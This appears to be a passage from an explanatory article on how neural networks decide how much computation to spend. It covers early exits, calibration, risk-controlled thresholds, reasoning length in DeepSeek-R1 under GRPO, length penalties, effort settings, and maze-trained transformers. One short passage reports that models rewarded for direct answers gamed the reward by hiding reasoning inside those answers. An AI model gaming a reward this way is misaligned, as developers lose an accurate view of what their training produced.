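The comparison with the threshold doesn't involve the correct answer. Raising each of the three probabilities from the first exit in the example to the fourth power, then rescaling them to add up to 1, gives about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. The entropy is now 0.45, so the network stops at the first exit. Doing this to every input would leave the top class unchanged, so the exit would be exactly as accurate as before, but its confidence would change, and with it the amount of computation.

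In practice, exits are often overconfident. Researchers measure this with the expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. A network that is always 90% confident and right 70% of the time has an error of 0.20. Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues found average errors of 0.16 to 0.21 across the exits of three image networks (*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, 2025). Temperature scaling, which softens or sharpens an exit's probabilities by one fitted factor, cut the error to 0.02 in all three.

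If every exit were overconfident to the same degree, the designer could largely compensate with a stricter threshold. But the degree varies with depth. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) gives figures for the eight exits of MSDNet, an image network built for early exits. From the first exit to the last, accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, while the calibration error rose from 0.062 to 0.139. The deeper exits were more often right, but also more overconfident. In language models, *SpecBound* (2026) describes the problem at the other end, with spuriously high confidence in the shallow layers. It divides the scores at layer ℓ of *L*, before they become probabilities, by a temperature that is higher in shallower layers:

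$$T_\ell = 1 + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right)$$

The designer chooses α. A correction that suits one kind of network could therefore make another worse.

In *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks*, Meronen, Trapp and colleagues (2023) changed how the exits compute their probabilities. They treated the weights in each exit's last layer as uncertain, averaged the predictions over plausible values of those weights, and then averaged over all the exits reached so far. This made predictions on hard images less certain, which should keep those images in the network longer. It also raised accuracy at the second-to-last exit of an MSDNet from 69.1% to 70.9%.

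Good calibration doesn't guarantee good stopping, because a calibrated exit may still fail to separate easy pictures from hard ones. Kubaty and colleagues deliberately made an MSDNet overconfident by sharpening the probabilities at its intermediate exits. Across a range of thresholds, it was more accurate than the calibrated network for the same amount of computation.

### Right early, wrong later

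More computation can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) took a trained image classifier, VGG-16, froze its weights and attached six classifiers along its depth to follow each prediction through the network. On pictures from 200 classes, the full network was right 59% of the time. For another 16% of the pictures, at least one intermediate classifier was right and the final one was wrong. In one case, the first intermediate classifier correctly identified a banana, and the final one called it ice cream. Across the networks they tested, up to half of the pictures that the final classifier got wrong had been classified correctly at an earlier point.

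No real stopping rule could recover all of these, because it would have to know which of seven predictions was correct. A confidence threshold recovers few of them. The early correct answers that the network later replaced with wrong ones had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct answers, so they usually fell below the threshold and the network continued. With the weights frozen, confidence-based exits raised VGG-16's accuracy by at most 1.8 percentage points, out of a possible 16. Average figures hide the problem. *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity* (2023) shows that accuracy over a whole test set can rise from exit to exit while the probability of the correct class falls for individual pictures.

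A confidence threshold also handles badly the inputs that the network can't classify correctly. For a quarter of the pictures, every exit in VGG-16 gave the wrong answer. Even a confidence score that perfectly predicted whether each answer was correct would be low for these pictures, so they would go through the whole network with no benefit, as in the labour-in-vain effect. Judged by the value of computation, the network should stop immediately on such pictures.

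Kubaty and colleagues therefore use a different ideal, in which the network stops if its current answer is right or if no later exit will be right. They trained a small network at each exit to predict whether either condition holds, using held-out pictures for which they knew the correct answer and the prediction at every exit. Its inputs are the probabilities of the five leading classes at the current exit and the earlier ones. With a quarter of the full computation, an MSDNet was 73.3% accurate when these predictions determined where it stopped, compared with 71.9% after temperature scaling and 71.4% with no correction. With three quarters of the computation, all three accuracies were practically equal.

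This score approximates the value of further computation better than confidence does, because it accounts for what the later layers could add. It still ignores how much computation an improvement would take, since it treats a correct answer at the next exit the same as one at the last. Unlike confidence, it also doesn't indicate whether the current answer is reliable, because a high score may mean that the network would misclassify the image at every exit.

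### CALM: exits for each token

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, brought early exits to text generation in a system called CALM. Their model had eight decoder layers, the layers that write the output, and it could stop at a different one for each token. They compared three confidence measures:

- The softmax gap is the difference between the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens.
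- Saturation is the similarity between the activations of the current layer and those of the layer before.
- The exit classifier is a small trained predictor of whether the current layer's top token matches the final layer's.

The table gives the average number of layers used per token with each measure. The designer allowed the output to differ from the full model's text by up to 0.25 on a dissimilarity scale from 0 to 1.

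| Confidence measure | Summarising news | Translation | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax gap | 2.62 | 1.76 | 1.03 |
| Saturation | 7.97 | 2.84 | 2.00 |
| Exit classifier | 4.51 | 2.97 | 1.37 |

The softmax gap saved the most layers, but it requires computing a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each exit. On summaries, this roughly doubled the total arithmetic, although the model still ran about 2.6 times as fast because the hardware could do the extra work in parallel.

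The threshold comes from a statistical test. The designer picks a measure of dissimilarity between two texts, a tolerance δ, and an acceptable probability of failure ε, here 5%. The procedure then starts from a strict threshold and tries looser ones in turn. For each, it runs the early-exit model and the full model on *n* sample prompts, computes their average dissimilarity Ê, and calculates

$$p = e^{-2n\,\max(0,\;\delta - \hat{E})^2}$$

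This bounds the chance of seeing an average as low as Ê if the true average were above the tolerance. If *p* is at most ε, the threshold passes. The procedure stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts and a tolerance of 0.10. A threshold of 0.85 gives an average dissimilarity of 0.05, so *p* is about 0.007 and it passes. At 0.80 the dissimilarity is 0.07, which is still under the tolerance, but *p* is about 0.17. The procedure keeps 0.85. (Schuster and colleagues used a tighter version of this bound.)

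With at least 95% probability, the resulting model stays within the tolerance on average, though an individual answer may still differ completely from the full model's. The guarantee concerns agreement with the full model, which may itself be wrong. If reference answers are available, the designer can instead limit how much worse the early-exit model does than the full one.

### Controlling the risk of stopping too soon

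CALM's test has since given way to less cautious versions. Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, applied the idea to image classification, image generation and other tasks. In one of their methods, the designer picks the lowest confidence threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R} + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \varepsilon$$

Here ε is the average loss the designer will tolerate, R̂ is the average loss from exiting early on *n* sample inputs, and *B* is the largest possible loss on one input. With 100 samples, a largest loss of 1 and a tolerance of 0.05, the measured loss must be at most 0.0405. The method assumes only that deeper exits are better on average. Assuming this for every input would contradict the findings on lost answers. When Jazbec and colleagues compare the two models' errors, they let inputs on which the early answer is better offset those on which it is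 worse. CALM's procedure didn't allow this offset, and Jazbec and colleagues report larger savings than it achieved.

*SAFE-KD* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each exit of an image network and limits the error rate among the inputs that leave there. This ties the threshold directly to correctness, unlike entropy thresholds such as those in *BranchyNet*. *SQUAD* (2026) addresses unreliable confidence by using agreement among several early-exit networks. Other researchers have applied risk-controlled thresholds to written reasoning, and *Conformal Thinking* (2026) adds a second, lower threshold at which the model gives up.

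Guarantees for single inputs are much harder to get. *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits* (2026) proves that if the average loss on a set of inputs is below a known bound, the network correctly classifies every input in the set whose entropy is below a certain threshold. For 100 inputs and a bound of 0.1, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.0005 nats, a thousandth of the threshold in the cat example. The threshold shrinks towards zero as the set grows. Calculating the loss also requires the correct answers, which aren't available when the network is in use.

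The average guarantees assume that later inputs come from the same distribution as the sample used to set the threshold, as *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) points out. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, measured how much the right threshold depends on the kind of text. He attached an exit halfway up a language model with 1.5 billion weights and required 90% of the tokens produced at that exit to be among those likely under the full model. A threshold of 0.30 was enough for arithmetic word problems, while explanations in Chinese needed 0.98. A threshold tuned on the arithmetic problems would therefore let far too many tokens exit early in the Chinese explanations.

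Bajpai and Hanawal adjust the threshold while the network is in use. Their system tries out several thresholds and learns to favour the one with the highest reward:

$$r = C \times G - \lambda i$$

*C* is the confidence at exit *i*, *G* is a separate network's estimate of how reliable that confidence is, and λ is the penalty per layer. Across several tasks, the system ran 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast as the full models and lost less than 2% in performance. But the reward doesn't include the correct answers, so if new inputs make both the confidence and the reliability estimate inaccurate, the system can't detect the problem.

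### Early exit in current language models

CALM's model needed only about 1.5 of its eight layers per token on news summaries, with almost no loss of quality, when the stopping rule used advance knowledge of which layers agreed with the final one. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested a similar rule on newer models. Their rule compared each layer's token scores with the final layer's, and they allowed accuracy to fall by up to five percentage points. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 2 could skip 4.7% of its layers and its successor Llama 3 only 0.2%. Of the six models they tested this way, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b skipped the most, at 7.3%.

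The two results aren't directly comparable, because Schuster and colleagues trained every layer of their model to predict tokens, while Wei and colleagues used models without such training. But further training also seems to reduce how much computation an early exit can save. In Pythia, a model with published snapshots from throughout its training, the middle layers resembled the final layer less as training went on. Wei and colleagues suggest that the decisive computation moves into the last layers. Early exits could save somewhat more computation in larger models.

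Exits can still save time in such models if a designer trains a component to read the intermediate layer. With one, Kaplan estimated speedups of 1.13 to 1.38 times on a model with 7 billion weights. Of the confidence measures he compared, the top probability, the gap between the top two probabilities, and the entropy worked about equally well. Similarity between neighbouring layers, the idea behind CALM's saturation measure, picked tokens for early exit no better than chance. The similar rule for looped models may work better because a looped model applies the same layers again, whereas the next layer of an ordinary network has different weights and can still change the answer.

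Kaplan's most striking result is that early exits sharply reduced arithmetic accuracy even with a confidence threshold. Three models each solved all 60 problems when run in full, but only 10, 12 and 28 with exits at half depth and a threshold of 0.7. Calibration had approved a threshold of just 0.30 on arithmetic for the smallest model, which solved only 11 problems even at 0.85. Asked for the mileage of a car that travels 75 miles on 5 gallons, one model wrote a plausible introduction and then gave the distance as 1,000 miles.

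The test for the threshold counted every token equally. In an answer of about 200 tokens, perhaps five contain the result, and the formulaic text around them is easy to predict at an early layer. Errors also build up, since each wrong token becomes part of the text the model continues from. A risk-controlled threshold would guard against arithmetic errors only if the designer defined the loss by whether the final answer was wrong.

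As in looped models, later tokens need activations from the layers that an early exit skipped. CALM copied the last computed activations to the skipped layers, which is only an approximation. *River-LLM* (2026) avoids the missing activations without retraining the model, and Kaplan cites speedups of 1.71 to 2.16 times on mathematics and programming.

Another approach, self-speculative decoding, uses the shallow layers to draft several tokens, which the full network then checks together. *HiSpec* (2025) adds an intermediate layer that rejects bad drafts before the full check, and its output is identical to that of ordinary generation. *SpecBound* also uses early exits to produce drafts. With this approach, overconfidence at an early exit wastes time on drafts that the full network rejects, but it doesn't put wrong tokens into the answer.

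## DeepSeek-R1 and later models: reasoning length learned from reward

A reasoning model stops reasoning when it generates the closing token, without a separate exit classifier or halting unit. This token has some probability at every position, and the chance that the reasoning ends at a given position follows PonderNet's formula, with the token's probability in place of the halting value. Small changes in this probability have a large effect on reasoning length. If it were 0.001 at every position, the reasoning would average 1,000 tokens, and at 0.0001 it would average 10,000. In a real model, the probability varies from token to token because it depends on the question and the reasoning so far.

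Software can override when a model stops reasoning, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes for s1, a reasoning model from Stanford and the University of Washington. A program ends the reasoning by inserting the closing token and a prompt for the final answer, or prolongs it by blocking the closing token and adding the word "Wait". Accuracy rose as s1 reasoned for longer. Without such a program, the length depends on how training has changed the closing token's probability.

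### Reward relative to a group

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described its training method, which began with R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. In mathematics, a program gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. It also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the required markers. The reward contained no term for length.

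The method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer's reward *rᵢ* with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

The result is the answer's advantage. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and all 16 follow the format. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no influence on the weights.

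Training raises the probability of every token, including the closing token, in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it in an answer with a negative one. If longer answers to a question are right more often than shorter ones, the model becomes less likely to stop early on such questions. PonderNet's training scores every possible stopping point within a single run. GRPO scores only complete answers, so any information about the value of more reasoning comes from comparing separate attempts that stopped at different points.

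As with the halting unit, these comparisons happen only during training. After training, the model could give a high probability to ending its reasoning because a check has just succeeded, or because its reasoning has reached the usual length for that kind of question.

### How the length grew

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The average length of its answers also rose steadily, which DeepSeek describes as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". But length and accuracy both jumped after an external change, when DeepSeek doubled the 32,768-token cap on answers at step 8,200 of 10,400. An answer cut off by the cap has no final result to reward, so the lower cap had probably been discouraging very long reasoning.

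The choice of algorithm can also affect answer length. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method, usually applies a small penalty at every token for departing from a reference model. These penalties add up over a long answer, and DeepSeek notes that they may keep answers from growing. GRPO applies the penalty separately from the reward.

DeepSeek first tried the method on models with 7 and 16 billion weights. As their answers grew longer, the models tended to repeat themselves, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully.

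The extra tokens helped the large model solve problems. DeepSeek tested the finished model, R1, on 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without such training, solved 24.7% with an average of 711. Taking GPT-4o's most common answer from 16 attempts at each problem used more tokens than R1 did but barely improved GPT-4o's score. R1 can build on or correct its earlier reasoning, whereas GPT-4o made each of the 16 attempts separately.

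### Length and difficulty in R1

On the same competition problems, R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens for the simple ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest, with difficulty measured by the rate of correct answers. DeepSeek counted tokens only for correct answers, so long failed attempts should not explain the rise. The rise clearly shows difficulty registration and is consistent with regulation. But harder competition problems also have longer solutions, and a mapping from problem to reasoning length learned from reward would produce the same pattern.

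R1 learned some of the pattern from examples. Before its reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained it on thousands of written solutions, many of them cleaned-up reasoning from R1-Zero. For sums such as 1 + 1, DeepSeek had another model write concise solutions. R1 later used fewer than 100 tokens on such sums, at least partly because it was imitating those examples.

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) compared token counts with accuracy and found that models without reasoning training also wrote more on harder problems. Reinforcement learning made R1's reasoning far longer, but a tendency to write more on hard problems may well have existed before that training.

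### What the extra tokens contain

R1's reasoning is public, so researchers can examine how it uses its tokens. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) divided 400 of its reasoning texts into stages. R1 usually restates the problem, works through to a first answer, reconsiders that answer one or more times, and settles on a final one. The restatement and the final decision each stayed about the same length across the four kinds of task they studied, and most of the variation in length came from the reconsidering.

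Marjanović and colleagues give an example of what they call rumination. R1 was asked how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. It quickly got 3, then repeatedly checked whether "half that much" could refer to something else. On competition mathematics, R1 repeated itself more as the difficulty level rose, so some of its extra length on hard problems is repetition.

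Marjanović and colleagues doubt that R1 is really monitoring its reasoning when it reconsiders an answer, because it keeps re-examining conclusions after checking them and writing that it is confident. In Nelson and Narens's account, learners stop working when their judgment of their learning reaches their target, but R1 often continues after expressing confidence. These expressions may be poor indicators of whatever does determine when R1 stops, so this is evidence against regulation by stated confidence, not against regulation in general.

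Marjanović and colleagues also looked for the best reasoning length on individual problems. They collected 50 answers to each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and sorted them by length. On several problems, accuracy first rose with length and then fell, and the average over all problems followed the same pattern. Multiplication gave a similar result for numbers of 7 to 11 digits. With up to 6 digits, R1 was right regardless of how long it reasoned, and with more than 12 it almost always failed. The decline at long lengths doesn't prove that extra reasoning does harm, because an early mistake may be what makes an attempt run long. But they also found cases in which R1 reached the right answer, wrongly rejected it, and ended with a different one.

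Response length also varied when the question stayed the same. They gave R1 100 factual questions, each with a passage of text. Its responses averaged 199 tokens when the passage was correct, 219 when it was false, and 1,311 when it was irrelevant. With the irrelevant passages, R1 said it didn't know in 94% of cases, so its longest responses mostly ended without an answer. Judged by the value of computation, most of its searches for a connection in those passages were a poor use of tokens, though such a search can be reasonable.

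### A bias that lengthens wrong answers

The growth in R1-Zero's response length may be weaker evidence that it was learning to reflect than many researchers thought. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that R1-Zero's base model already wrote "wait" and "aha" before any reinforcement learning, and that the usual form of GRPO is biased towards long wrong answers.

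The bias comes from dividing each answer's contribution to the loss by its number of tokens, |*oᵢ*|. Leaving aside other terms, each token then has a weight of

$$w_i = \frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

With 4 right answers out of 16, as before, the weights are:

| Answer | Advantage | Weight per token at 1,000 tokens | Weight per token at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.73 | 0.00173 | 0.000173 |
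| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.00058 | −0.000058 |

Each token in a 10,000-token wrong answer therefore gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 1,000-token one. Training suppresses short wrong answers more strongly than long ones, so the model's wrong answers become longer. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones, and both effects occur whether or not the extra tokens helped.

Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on competition mathematics, with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. At first, answers grew along with the reward in both. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had nearly levelled off, but Dr. GRPO prevented this. It also made wrong answers substantially shorter on five mathematics tests without reducing accuracy. A Llama model with 3 billion weights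 showed the same difference. So part of the growth in length was useful, or at least accompanied learning, and part was a by-product of GRPO's formula.

Other papers also report evidence of this bias, but they differ on its size. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that after GRPO training, a small Qwen model's wrong answers were much longer than its right ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect on GRPO training as fairly minor, because right and wrong answers push length in opposite directions by roughly equal amounts. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a related method.

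It is unknown how much of R1's reasoning length comes from this bias. Liu and colleagues attribute the division by length to GRPO, but the formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't include it, and they ran their experiments on much smaller models. They also found the bias in all five public PPO programs they examined, even though PPO's mathematical definition doesn't include it.

This bias can be mistaken for effort regulation. Training pushes wrong answers to be longer, and a model gives more wrong answers to hard questions. If the model can recognise such questions, it may learn to write more on them even where writing more doesn't help. The bias also makes failed attempts longer than successful ones, which makes the two harder to compare.

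### Putting a price on length

With a reward for correctness alone, GRPO has no reason to shorten reasoning on easy questions. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly four times, in 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. All four rewards are 1, so all four advantages are zero. Developers can change this by subtracting a price γ for each token, as in the reward that De Sabbata and colleagues used:

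$$r_i = \text{correct}_i - \gamma\,|o_i|$$

The advantages are now about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training favours the shortest answer. The size of the length penalty, γ, makes no difference here, because when every answer is right, γ scales both the differences between rewards and their standard deviation, and cancels out. Even a tiny penalty therefore pushes the model strongly towards shorter answers on questions it always gets right, unless the developer removes the division by the standard deviation.

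On a hard question, correctness still affects the reward more than length does. If a right answer gets 1, a wrong one gets 0, and the penalty is 0.05 per thousand tokens, a right answer of 12,000 tokens scores 0.4 and a wrong one of 2,000 scores −0.1. A right answer would have to reach 22,000 tokens to score that low. Training with a length penalty can thus produce short reasoning on easy questions and long reasoning on hard ones, even if the trained model never uses the penalty itself to set the length of its reasoning.

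Mellum2, a language model that can answer with or without separate reasoning, was trained with a different kind of penalty. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), its developers noticed that its direct answers were filling up with reasoning, so they reduced the reward for correct direct answers that contained words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm". Near the end of training, mathematics answers contained an average of 0.6 of these words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty.

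*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) suggests why reasoning spreads in this way. It examined groups of five answers and measured how closely each resembled the model's reasoning mode. Right answers scored higher on this measure in 57.8% of comparisons when only one answer in the group was right, and in 40.5% when four were right. A lone right answer also has the largest advantage, so training most strongly reinforces the answers that look most like reasoning. A single training step with these advantages moved the model towards its reasoning mode. Unlike the length bias, this effect is partly tied to success, because it comes from answers that were right when most others in the group were wrong.

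Another approach is to set a token budget, but R1 did not reliably keep to limits stated in the prompt. In a small trial, Marjanović and colleagues rewarded a model for staying within its budget and found a tradeoff between obeying the limit and answering correctly. A program that cuts off the reasoning and asks for an answer is more reliable. On GSM8K, R1 averaged 1,388 tokens without a cut-off, and such cut-offs removed nearly half of its output with no substantial loss of accuracy. Much of R1's reasoning on these easy questions was therefore unnecessary, and an outside program, rather than R1 itself, shortened it.

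Developers can also train a model to choose between reasoning and answering directly. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) describes several methods that give a higher reward for a correct direct answer than for a correct answer after reasoning. Suppose the rewards are 1.2 and 1, and a wrong answer earns 0. On an easy question that the model gets right 90% of the time directly and 98% of the time with reasoning, answering directly earns 1.08 on average and reasoning earns 0.98. On a hard question with chances of 30% and 70%, the averages are 0.36 and 0.70, so reasoning earns more. A model that learned to always make the choice with the higher average reward would act as if it had estimated both chances, though it might only have learned which kinds of question call for reasoning.

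In practice, models earned the higher reward by writing out their reasoning inside the supposedly direct answer. One remedy is to cap the length of direct answers, but no single cap works well, because one high enough for complex questions lets through almost all the disguised reasoning on simple ones.

Some developers now make length control a regular part of training. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) reports a stage of reinforcement learning devoted to it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models for different amounts of reasoning, each with its own length penalty and context window (the amount of text it can handle at once). Users of the released models choose among three modes with reasoning lengths learned in training, from direct answers to a maximum setting that also adds a special instruction to the prompt.

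### What more effort buys

More reasoning still raises accuracy in recent models, but the gains require many more tokens. *Exstill* (2026) collects figures from several developers. Raising the effort of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increased its average on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3%, with about 2.5 times as many tokens. Raising the effort of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, from high to maximum increased its score on a coding test from 31.4% to 34.5%, with about 75,000 tokens per task instead of about 50,000.

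An average can hide a larger gain on hard questions. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on 160 items at low and high effort. Overall accuracy was 82.5% at low effort and 86.3% at high effort. On the third of the items that people found hardest, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 69.2%, while the easiest third showed no such gain. (The match between token counts and human response times was about the same at both settings.) A user who raises the effort for every question therefore gets extra reasoning on many questions that don't benefit from it, unless the model limits its own reasoning on those.

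### What the user sets and what the model determines

The leading developers say that their models reason less on easier tasks. OpenAI offers effort levels from "none" to "max", depending on the model, and states that within a level its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks. The reasoning may range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. A separate "pro" mode does more work on each request at any given level.

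Anthropic's *Effort* page lists five levels and calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Anthropic's strongest generally available model, Claude Fable 5.2, defaults to "high", and Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to "medium". Both always use what Anthropic calls adaptive thinking, in which the model determines whether and how long to reason on each request. Earlier Claude models accepted a fixed budget of reasoning tokens. Anthropic's *migration guide* says that Claude Fable 5 rejects such budgets and that they have no direct replacement.

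| Models | The user sets | The model determines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 models | Effort level, standard or pro mode, and a cap on all output | How many tokens to use within the level |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | One of five effort levels and a cap on all output | Whether to reason on a request, and for how long |
| DeepSeek-V4 | One of three modes | How long to reason within the mode |

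Only the cap is a firm limit. In both companies' products, it covers both the reasoning and the visible answer, so a model can reach it before writing any of the answer. OpenAI recommends leaving at least 25,000 tokens free at first.

The effort level works less directly, as part of the text that the model reads. The prompt format of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reproduced in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026), contains a line giving the reasoning effort as a number from 1 to 100. Anthropic's software also writes the effort value into the prompt, according to the company's *adaptive thinking* page. Adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message similarly makes Claude less likely to reason, and asking it to think hard makes it more likely to. The effort level affects more than reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*,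 a higher level in programming work leads Claude to read more files, run more checks and go further before it consults the user.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude makes the remaining choice on each request by weighing how complex the input is and whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer. If that is accurate, the model estimates something close to the value of computation. But the documentation describes behaviour for customers and includes no experiments on the mechanism. The same description would fit a model that had only learned to answer factual questions at once and to reason about mathematics.

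The settings are also an unreliable measure for researchers. Anthropic warns that the same setting produces a different amount of reasoning in Claude Sonnet 5.5 than in its predecessor. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) reports a less visible change, found when 20 earlier prompts were sent again to DeepSeek's service with identical settings. DeepSeek had replaced the model behind the name, and the new model's reasoning was four to five times shorter on every problem.

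## Transformers trained on mazes: reasoning length away from the training data

Outsiders can't check whether a commercial model's reasoning length comes from an estimate of difficulty or from its training examples, because companies keep the training data secret. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch to solve mazes. They knew every example it had learned from and could calculate how hard each maze was. They conclude that the length of its reasoning depended on how close a maze was to the training data, not on how much work the maze required.

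### An exact measure of difficulty

A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. It keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. Each cell *n* has a score

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is an estimate of the steps that remain. Here *h* is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* repeatedly closes the open cell with the lowest score and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list. It stops when it closes the goal.

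In one of Palod and colleagues' examples, the grid has no obstacles and the goal is three columns and one row from the start. The start scores 0 + 4 = 4. The neighbour one column nearer the goal scores 1 + 3 = 4, and the neighbour on the opposite side scores 1 + 5 = 6, so A* leaves that one for later. It closes 8 cells and adds 17 to the open list before it finds the four-step path. A program writes each of these 25 operations as a short line with the cell's coordinates and its values of *g* and *h*. The length of this record, the trace, is therefore proportional to the number of operations. Palod and colleagues use that number as their measure of difficulty, which is exact only for A*.

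### Training on one kind of maze

Palod and colleagues generated 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells with Wilson's algorithm, which is equally likely to produce any loop-free maze on that grid. They trained a small transformer with about 380 million weights, starting from random values. It learned by imitation, without rewards, to predict each next token of the A* trace and then of the path.

They tested it on 100 empty grids and on 1,000 new mazes of each of five kinds. Kruskal's algorithm also makes loop-free mazes, with more short dead ends, while randomized depth-first search makes loop-free mazes with more long corridors. The "drunkard's walk" carves out caves by wandering at random. The Searchformer style, named after an earlier maze-solving model, turns 30% to 50% of the cells into walls. The last two kinds can contain loops.

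The same group published fuller figures in a revised companion paper, *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), for which they also trained a second model on Searchformer-style mazes.

| Test mazes | Can contain loops | Correct paths after training on Wilson mazes | Correct paths after training on Searchformer-style mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | No | 79.9% | 40.8% |
| Kruskal | No | 83.2% | 44.6% |
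| Depth-first | No | 54.0% | 19.9% |
| Drunkard's walk | Yes | 0% | 62.1% |
| Searchformer-style | Yes | 0% | 56.2% |

On Wilson mazes, the first model's traces were longer when A* needed more operations. The rank correlation, which compares only how the mazes rank on these two measures, was 0.98. The ordinary correlation was 0.40, perhaps because some traces ran far too long. On Searchformer-style mazes, both correlations were 0.02.

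The model found a valid path on only 5 of the 100 empty grids, and some of its traces ran to the limit of 32,000 tokens. A correct trace could not exceed about 4,800 tokens, because each grid has 484 open cells, A* adds and closes each cell at most once, and each operation takes five tokens.

### Does length reflect closeness to the training data?

Palod and colleagues argue that the model approximately recalls A* traces on familiar mazes, which makes trace length appear to match a maze's difficulty. This match disappears as mazes become less like the training data. In their view, trace length depends on how far a maze is from the training data, not on how much work it requires.

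The experiment shows that a near-perfect match between length and difficulty can vanish on unfamiliar problems. It is weaker evidence that the model had learned to map inputs to lengths. If the model had mapped each kind of maze to a length, its traces for Wilson mazes would all have been about equally long, but their lengths ranked the mazes almost exactly by difficulty. More likely, the model ran something like the search and stopped when it reached the goal, so harder mazes produced longer traces. Valmeekam and colleagues checked whether each operation in a trace was legal, for example whether the model closed only cells on its open list. Among the Wilson mazes it solved, 97.7% of the traces passed.

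Another experiment counts against a simple mapping. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces had between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens, then tested it on mazes that A* solves in fewer than 1,000 tokens. It solved 72.8% of them, and 93.2% of those solutions had legal traces. A model that could only reproduce familiar lengths should have had trouble with these mazes. The model's procedure did not extend far to harder mazes. Its accuracy fell to 35% when A* needed 3,500 to 4,000 tokens, and to 16% at 4,000 to 4,500.

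The two kinds of maze with loops are a poor test of how trace length varies with difficulty, because the model solved none of them. Across all five kinds of maze, 36% of its traces contained a malformed operation, and a malformed trace may continue until it hits the limit, however long a trace the maze requires. Kruskal and depth-first mazes would be a better test, since they are unfamiliar but the model can often solve them. Valmeekam and colleagues report separate correlations only for Wilson and Searchformer-style mazes. But the model solved 83% of the Kruskal mazes, nearly always with a legal trace, so trace length probably correlated with difficulty there too.

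Difficulty for A* also differs from difficulty for the network. An empty grid is easy for a person and usually for A*, but the network failed on 95 of 100. By failure rate, these grids were among the network's hardest problems, so a system that works longer where it is likely to fail would produce long traces on them. A broken procedure would too, so the long traces don't show that the network regulates its effort, but the result can't rule out a link between trace length and difficulty for the network.

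The idea of distance from the training data needs a measure as well. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, use the total variation distance between the training distribution *P* and the test distribution *Q*:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no problems in common. A proven upper limit on test error rises with this distance, but at a distance of 1 it exceeds the largest possible error and so doesn't constrain the error at all.

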